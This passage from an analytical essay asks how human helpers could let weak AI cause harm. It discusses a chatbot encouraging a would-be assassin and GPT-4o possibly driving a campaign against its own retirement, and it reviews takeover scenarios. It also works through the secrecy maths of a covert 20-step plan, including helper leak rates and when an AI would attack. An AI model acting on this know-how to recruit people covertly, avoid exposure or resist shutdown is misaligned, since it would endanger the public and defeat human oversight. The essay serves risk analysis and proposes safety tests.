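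Two psychiatrists thought the chatbot had probably influenced Chail. One, who was treating him in hospital, said his loneliness and suicidal thoughts would have made him especially vulnerable to its apparent encouragement. The other, the prosecution's expert, thought its supportive replies might have strengthened his intentions. Hilliard accepted that by Christmas Chail was psychotic and believed he would join Sarai after death, but found that he had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting in hospital, with a further five years on licence.

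Chail told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered Sarai saying that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this. That would have been a strange thing for Sarai to tell him if it had been pursuing a plan to kill the Queen. Its replies look more like comfort or agreement, given one message at a time. They were still dangerous, because a friend who heard what Chail told Sarai might have called the police.

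### Influence without direction

A chatbot influences people if it changes what they believe, feel or do. To direct them, it must also have an aim and get them to take steps towards that aim. The chatbots in these cases all influenced people, but it is unclear whether any of them directed people.

*Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* argues that the term "parasitic AI" should include systems that use people to pursue a machine's goals. Its example is a fungus that makes an ant climb to a good height for spreading spores. The post is right that the fungus can harm the ant without being conscious. But the fungus reliably gets the ant to the right place, whereas Sarai both encouraged Chail to go ahead and gave him his reason to stop. The Spiral Personas are more like the fungus, since many of their users did spread similar texts, though a chain letter can also get people to spread it.

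Chat logs would be much better evidence than public posts of whether GPT-4o directed the campaign. If it did, the logs should contain messages in which it brought up its retirement with users who hadn't mentioned it, asked them to write to OpenAI, and later checked whether they had. They should also contain similar requests to people who had never seen each other's posts.

These cases support the premise that a program doesn't have to be very intelligent to get people to act, since Sarai influenced Chail even though it contradicted itself. The users who kept posting for months without pay also give some support to the premise that enough helpers would continue. But the cases don't test the third premise, that a program can tell whether people did their tasks and can combine the results. A persona on Reddit often received another account's reply only when its user pasted the reply into the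 chat. The #keep4o posts didn't have to fit together, and the campaign could succeed even if many were badly written or never appeared. A burglary depends much more on each task being done on time, because the van has to be outside when someone opens the door.

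## How human helpers change the level of capability at which an AI is dangerous

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which people judge an AI able to cause a given degree of harm. Developers usually test for it by checking what a model can do by itself. If people did part of the work, a less capable AI could cause the same harm, so the threshold should be lower. How much lower depends on which abilities the helpers supply and how often they fail or tell others what they are doing.

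In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kaj Sotala describes several routes to disaster. They are "disjunctive" because any one of them would be enough, so showing that one is unlikely does not show that AI is safe. Earlier work had concentrated on superintelligent AI, but Sotala also covers dangerous abilities that could appear in much narrower systems.

### Decisive and major advantages

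Many writers on AI takeover ask when an AI could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technology and other advantages for "complete world domination". Sotala thinks this threshold is too high, because an AI could cause a catastrophe without ever dominating the world, for example by destroying most of humanity and itself in the same attack. He therefore defines a major strategic advantage as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to society. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves serious damage around the world and ten million or more deaths.

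No real case of an AI acting through people has come close to that, but the reasoning also applies to smaller harms. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a blog post about the chapter, Sotala suggests asking how good an AI would have to be at one particular thing to be dangerous, with "dangerous" defined according to the risk.

Sotala calls such abilities crucial capabilities and discusses three: biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. An AI that was good enough at one of these could be a catastrophic risk even if it was mediocre at everything else. He calls this a "dumb" AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning an AI that can handle a wide range of tasks but is mediocre at most of them.

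The threshold for a crucial capability depends on the world's defences as well as on the AI. Sotala's example is biological warfare, where the skill an attacker needs depends on how well countries can respond to an outbreak. The same is true of more ordinary crimes. A program that forges invoices might fool a warehouse that never checks them but fail at one that phones its suppliers.

Some positions come with so much power that their holder needs no special ability to do harm. Sotala points out that a person of ordinary intelligence who controlled a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. He adds in the chapter (also published in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, 2024) that an AI might have to persuade only one person if that person was a head of state. He thinks the world has avoided such catastrophes because of the values of the people in key positions.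 If he is right, a moderately persuasive AI could be very dangerous if it had access to someone in such a position. But a head of state's advisers and rivals would presumably want to know where a sudden plan for war had come from.

Sotala notes that an AI good at social manipulation could also make up for its other weaknesses by recruiting people who have the skills it lacks, and that it could blackmail them with secrets obtained by hacking.

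### When an AI would risk an attack

Human allies may also affect when an AI would choose to attack. Sotala uses a simple formula for this. An AI that weighs up its options will attack if

P × EU(success) + (1 − P) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation)

where P is its chance of success and EU is expected utility, or how good it expects an outcome to be for its own goals. Say that an AI values success at 100, failure at −50 because people would shut it down, and continued cooperation at 10. It will attack if its chance of success is above 40%. If it had human allies who would protect it after a failed attempt, failure might cost it only 10, and it would attack at anything above 18%.

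Sotala says that protection by allies makes an attack more likely, but that an AI's reluctance to lose its allies makes one less likely. If the same allies made peaceful cooperation worth 40 to the AI, it would attack only if its chance of success was above 45%. So allies don't always lower the threshold, and an AI that gets most of what it wants from willing people has less reason to turn on them.

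Competition between AIs could lower the dangerous level of capability again. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many AIs of modest ability attack even though each expects to fail, because each expects to do even worse if a stronger rival acts first. Some of them do catastrophic damage before people contain them. This reasoning doesn't apply to a fixed set of rules such as the Daemon, which doesn't estimate its chances and would carry on even if they were hopeless.

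An AI might also gain power without attacking anyone or escaping from its owners. Sotala describes one that officially only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, so the staff follow it rather than risk their jobs by going against it. But the AI had to be very good at its work to earn that social authority. Staff would not defer for long to Luna, the shop manager that forgot its own attendance policy.

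### Arguments that modest persuasion is enough

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Persuasion Tools* that AI could change who holds power well before anyone builds AGI. His first premise is that weak persuasion tools already exist. Political campaigns test their messages on different groups, and recommendation algorithms choose much of what people read. He also imagines a "coach" that reads a conversation and tells its user what to say next. The coach could be useful even if it was not capable enough to hold the conversation itself.

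He also assumes that such tools can improve a lot without general intelligence. A program can learn from millions of conversations with similar people, whereas past propagandists got slow and unclear feedback. Finally, he assumes that defences will improve too, but perhaps not fast enough to keep up.

If so, even small improvements could matter. A tool that made an idea spread 10% faster in each round of sharing would make it almost eleven times as common as an otherwise equal rival after 25 rounds (1.1^25 ≈ 10.8), provided the advantage lasted and the rival's supporters had no such tool. Kokotajlo expected fewer and stronger ideologies as a result, and a society that was worse at noticing and solving problems. He thought the change would probably be gradual and not very large. He gave only a 5% chance that this problem was more important than alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals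 people intend.

The AI in this argument can be very weak, because it needs no plan. In a discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo imagined people who program a tool, as a joke, to persuade others to make as many paperclips as possible. They try it on themselves, it works, and they then do all the planning, research and fighting needed to fill the world with paperclips. He called this "super unrealistic", but he expected people to use persuasion tools on themselves to become more faithful to beliefs they already held.

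A reader replied that anyone recruiting for paperclips would lose to people with more attractive values, and Kokotajlo agreed. A weak AI with a strange goal would therefore have to give people some other reason to help and hide its real goal. An AI whose goal many people already share could recruit more easily, but its followers might have pursued that goal without it.

The essay *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* assumes that AI progress stalls for a long time at a moderate level. Its AI can run only in one large data centre, and people would probably shut it down if it tried to take power openly. But the AI understands history and psychology extremely well, so it plans to make shutting it down unpopular.

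The essay claims that perhaps 25 to 30% of people will readily adopt fanatical new beliefs. They would be the AI's base, and companies and politicians would have an interest in pleasing them. The same messages from the AI would offer believers a religion, promise economic renewal to more sceptical people, and hint to the powerful that resistance is pointless. As public values changed, people would relax the limits they had placed on the AI, so it would never have to break them.

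The essay's argument depends heavily on the 25 to 30% figure, but the essay gives no source for it. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk considerably by the time the researchers contacted participants again, although an AI that kept talking to people might have a more lasting effect. The #keep4o campaign looks a little like the beginning of the essay's scenario, but it only delayed GPT-4o's retirement.

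*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* responds to the view that power works like an efficient market, in which people notice any new trick and adapt to it. Its main premise is that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over countries with human abilities, through skill as well as luck. An AI could therefore help a group of ambitious people and put more effort into those who made progress. The essay also assumes that a dictator's power would be enough for the AI, since dictators can order people to build whatever infrastructure it needs. It treats users with AI psychosis as evidence that existing models can get some people to act against their own interests.

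Backing many people at once helps an AI if the failed attempts do it no harm. If it supported 100 would-be dictators, each with a 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.99^100). But about 99 would fail, and some of them might reveal that the AI had advised them.

The essay is about a superintelligence, and *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* assumes a patient strategist with a superb understanding of people. Both AIs are weak only in that they have no bodies or legal powers. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagined an AI closer to a weak one, a likeable chatbot that isn't very clever. Several talented people become attached to it and cooperate because they all trust it. They could then do most of the thinking as well. But the commenter noticed that the people who seemed most attached to chatbots were mostly not the engineers and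 security experts who would be most useful.

### An illustration with twenty steps

A made-up plan can show how far extra people could make up for low competence. The plan has 20 steps, and every step must succeed. Each helper does their step correctly with probability 0.9 and exposes the whole plan with probability 0.02. If *n* helpers work on each step at the same time, the step fails only if all of them fail. Assuming that everyone's successes and leaks are independent, the chance that the plan works and stays secret is

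(1 − 0.1^*n*)^20 × 0.98^(20*n*)

| Helpers per step | All steps succeed | Nobody exposes the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 67% | 8% |
| 2 | 82% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 98% | 30% | 29% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 13% | 13% |

Extra people can replace competence only up to a point. A second helper for each step makes the plan more than four times as likely to work. A third lowers the chance again, because each step was already fairly likely to succeed and there are now 60 people who might talk. With one helper per step who succeeds 98% of the time, the plan has about a 45% chance of working, which is better than with any number of less reliable people working at the same time.

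The program can do better if it can check the work. If it starts with one ordinary helper per step and hires a second only after the first has failed, its chance of success rises to about 53%. It also needs about 22 people on average instead of 40, so fewer people could reveal the plan. If it can hire as many replacements as necessary, the chance is about 64%. Both estimates assume that the program notices every failure in time, which the agents in real trials often didn't. A program that can't check the work has to hire the spare people in advance and accept the higher risk of a leak.

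### Errors that helpers share

Assuming that helpers fail independently may overstate how useful a second helper is. Two people with the same wrong address will both go to the wrong house. In the illustration, suppose half of each helper's 10% failure rate comes from bad instructions that affect everyone on the step. Two helpers per step would then give a 15% chance of success instead of 36%, and three would give 11%. Hiring more people doesn't correct an AI's mistakes unless some of them notice the mistakes and are willing to point them out.

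Leaks can depend on each other too. A courier who arrives to collect a bicycle and meets another courier with the same instructions will probably wonder what is going on. One arrest could also lead the police to the account the AI used to hire everyone else. But a single leak is enough to stop this plan. If leaks come in clusters, with several in some plans and none in others, a plan is more likely to avoid them altogether than the table suggests.

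In the illustration, every leak also ends the plan. But a helper might tell a friend who doesn't care, or a police officer who doesn't believe a story about a computer program. A more realistic leak rate would count only the leaks that lead someone to stop the plan.

### How often real conspirators talk

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how often people in real conspiracies reveal them. He wanted to show that enormous scientific hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come to light. If *N* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of revealing it in a year, his formula for the probability that it comes out within *t* years is

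L = 1 − e^(−*t*φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes derived *p* from three scandals that insiders exposed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) secretly monitored internet users through its PRISM programme, which Edward Snowden revealed. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from men with syphilis. FBI laboratories used unsound forensic tests that helped convict innocent people.

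| Scandal | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

These rates are far lower than the illustration's 2% per helper, which would be about 80 times the FBI rate and nearly 5,000 times the PRISM rate if the 20-step plan took a year. With 100 helpers who leaked at the FBI rate, Grimes's formula gives a 2.4% chance of exposure during that year, compared with 87% in the table. An AI with helpers that discreet could hire five people for every step with little risk of exposure.

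But Grimes deliberately chose numbers that favour the conspirators. His figure of 30,000 people for PRISM is the whole staff of the NSA, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. If only 300 people knew, each of them was about 100 times as likely to talk as he estimated. He also leaves out discovery by outsiders, though in the AISI incident a student from outside the project warned the open-source maintainer about the malicious code.

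Grimes may also have erred in the other direction, because he used only conspiracies that came to light. The ones that stayed secret presumably had more discreet members, and nobody can include them. He admits this but thinks his other choices more than offset it.

The people in Grimes's examples also had careers to lose. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving. An NSA employee who talks may go to prison, while someone who did one errand for a stranger online would lose perhaps $25 and might avoid trouble by going to the police first. A weak AI's knowing helpers would therefore probably leak much more often than Grimes's officials, and 2% may be too low for a serious crime.

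An AI could threaten its human helpers to discourage them from talking, but that would also give them more to report. Killing them is also risky. Grimes considers a conspiracy whose members quickly disappear and expects the rest to panic, which would make each of them more likely to talk. The Daemon begins by killing two programmers, and anyone else who had worked for Sobol might well have gone to the police if they had made the connection.

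Grimes counts only people who know enough to reveal the deception, so Tom, who unknowingly moves a stolen bicycle, would not count. Tom endangers the plan only if someone starts looking for the bicycle. A plan carried out by people who don't know they are part of it might therefore stay hidden for a long time and then be exposed quickly.

Grimes also calculated how many people could keep a secret for five years with at most a 5% chance of exposure. At his lowest rate, about 2,500 people could. The same formula gives about 40 people at the FBI rate. At 2% a year, no more than two people could keep a secret for even one year within the same 5% limit. He concludes that conspiracies that stay secret probably do so because they are small rather than because their members are especially discreet.

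Oddly, his formula gives any conspiracy at least a 37% chance of staying secret for its first year, however many people are in on it, because the term φ can never exceed 1. This hardly matters for a group of a hundred people at the FBI rate. At 2% per person, however, the formula gives only a 58% chance of exposure within a year, well below the illustration's 87%. The assumption that leaks are independent is also doubtful, because someone who hears that another helper has talked to the police has a good reason to do the same. Grimes kept this assumption in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which treats the process as "memoryless", so that past events don't affect the chance of a leak.

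### What an AI adds to human leaders

Human leaders have always been able to get people to do terrible things, so it is fair to ask what an AI adds. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites dictators as proof that persuasion can be enough to take over a country. But societies already live with this danger and have police, courts and political rivals to limit it.

Unlike a human leader, an AI can talk to thousands of people at once at little cost, and arresting a person may not stop it. Many people with violent ambitions could never lead anyone because they have no charisma or are bad at organising, but an AI could find and manage helpers for them. The danger would then come mainly from more people being able to attempt violence, even if the AI was no better than a competent human organiser.

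The danger also depends on who else has such an AI. Another reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that if AI makes everyone more persuasive, more people will compete for power, and power may end up more widely spread. This is plausible if the tools are cheap and similar. If one company or government has a much better tool than the rest, power would probably become more concentrated.

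Another objection is that helpers will notice something wrong and refuse, as the two software maintainers whom agents pressured did. Refusals slow a plan down, but they are much more likely to stop it if people also report what they were asked to do.

Suppose an AI needs 20 helpers and half of the people it asks refuse. If one in ten of those who refuse goes to the police, the chance that the AI finds all 20 before anyone reports it is about 15%. If only one in a hundred does, the chance is about 82%. Most people would not report a request to collect a parcel, but many would report a request to steal one. The objection is therefore strong against plans whose steps look criminal and much weaker against plans that can be divided into ordinary errands.

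Dividing the work among helpers takes skill, so one objection is that an AI able to run such a plan is no longer weak. This is largely right about an AI that makes its own plan. It would have to split the work so that no step looked suspicious, describe each step clearly, recognise failures and react to surprises. Helpers can't easily do this for the AI unless they know the plan, and then they are a much greater threat to its secrecy. Cortés, similarly, had few soldiers of his own but was a skilled strategist.

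The objection is less convincing when a person supplies the plan, as Sobol did in *Daemon*. The program then only needs to find people, pass on instructions and check results. Human helpers therefore greatly reduce how capable an AI must be to get physical work done, obtain signatures or enter buildings, but they reduce the planning ability it needs much less. An AI that is bad at planning can still be dangerous with many helpers, but mostly as a tool of someone who plans well.

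### When an AI no longer needs people

People who worry about weak AI think human helpers make it more dangerous. *AI-enabled coups*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, gives a reason to think that needing human help can also limit the danger. Someone who wants to seize a country normally needs soldiers, officials and other staff, any of whom may refuse, resign or warn the public. A more capable AI could remove this limit on what a leader can do by doing their work.

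In the 20-step illustration, an AI that could do 15 of the steps itself, with a 98% chance of success at each and no risk of a leak, would need people for only five. With two helpers for each of those five, the plan would have a 57% chance of succeeding in secret, compared with 36% when people did all 20. Much of the improvement comes from reducing the number of people who might talk from 40 to 10.

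A more capable AI is therefore more dangerous partly because it needs fewer people. Sotala similarly lists a high level of automation among the factors that make an attack by an AI more likely. An AI that depends on human workers for its electricity would harm itself by harming them, but it would have less to lose if machines already ran the power stations.

Keeping people formally involved may not be enough. Sotala mentions missile defence systems whose operators have only a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, which is probably too little time for a real decision. Soldiers who have to be persuaded to join a coup can do much more to stop it than these operators can do to stop the computer's plan.

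One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a leader who relies on AI to seize power also makes it easier for the AI to take power for itself, because the leader has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it. The soldiers and officials whom the AI replaces would therefore have been a check on both the leader and the AI.

An AI might also use human helpers to reach a point where it no longer needs them. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what a very persuasive AI would do with its power if it couldn't run civilisation without people. Another reader replied that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots and only then take over. This plan would only work if people kept building the robots without becoming suspicious. But it is a reason to pay attention to what an AI's helpers are building, as well as how many helpers it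 has.

### Rules about manipulation, and tests with people

AI companies and regulators disagree about whether persuasion belongs on the list of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for severe harms. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks and left it to other policies, such as its rules on political campaigning. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess.

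Rules on manipulation cover the part of the weak-AI argument that depends on changing people's beliefs. They apply quite well to *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, where an AI sets out to change what large numbers of people want, but much less well to a marketplace where an AI hires people. An agent that pays Tom $25 to move a bicycle has hardly manipulated him, since he wanted the money and the job looked ordinary. A model could hire him even if it scored low on every test of persuasion.

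The petition experiments suggest that a developer whose persuasion tests measure only changes of opinion could easily miss a model that is good at getting people to act.

The 2023 exercise in which GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA is still one of the closest things to a safety test of an AI together with a person it recruited, but it involved only one worker and one small task. The AI Village and Andon Labs have since observed agents working with people for weeks or months. Neither tried to measure how much more harm an agent could do with helpers than alone, and their staff often stepped in when something went wrong.

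A developer could measure that difference with harmless tasks. It could give an agent a plan of 20 errands, a budget and access to paid volunteers who had agreed to take part in a study without knowing which requests came from the agent. The researchers would secretly tell some volunteers to do a job badly or send a false photograph. They would run the plan with the agent alone, with the agent and its helpers, and with a human organiser and the same helpers. They would record how many steps succeeded, how many failures the agent or human organiser noticed, and how many people reported that something seemed wrong.

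Repeating the test with models of different ability would show which models gained the most from helpers. If a small model with helpers did nearly as well as a large one, a threshold based on the model alone would be much too high. If the small model failed because it sent people to the wrong places and never noticed, the helpers would not have made it much more dangerous. The results would still be weak evidence about real crimes, because volunteers in an approved study know they are unlikely to get into trouble.
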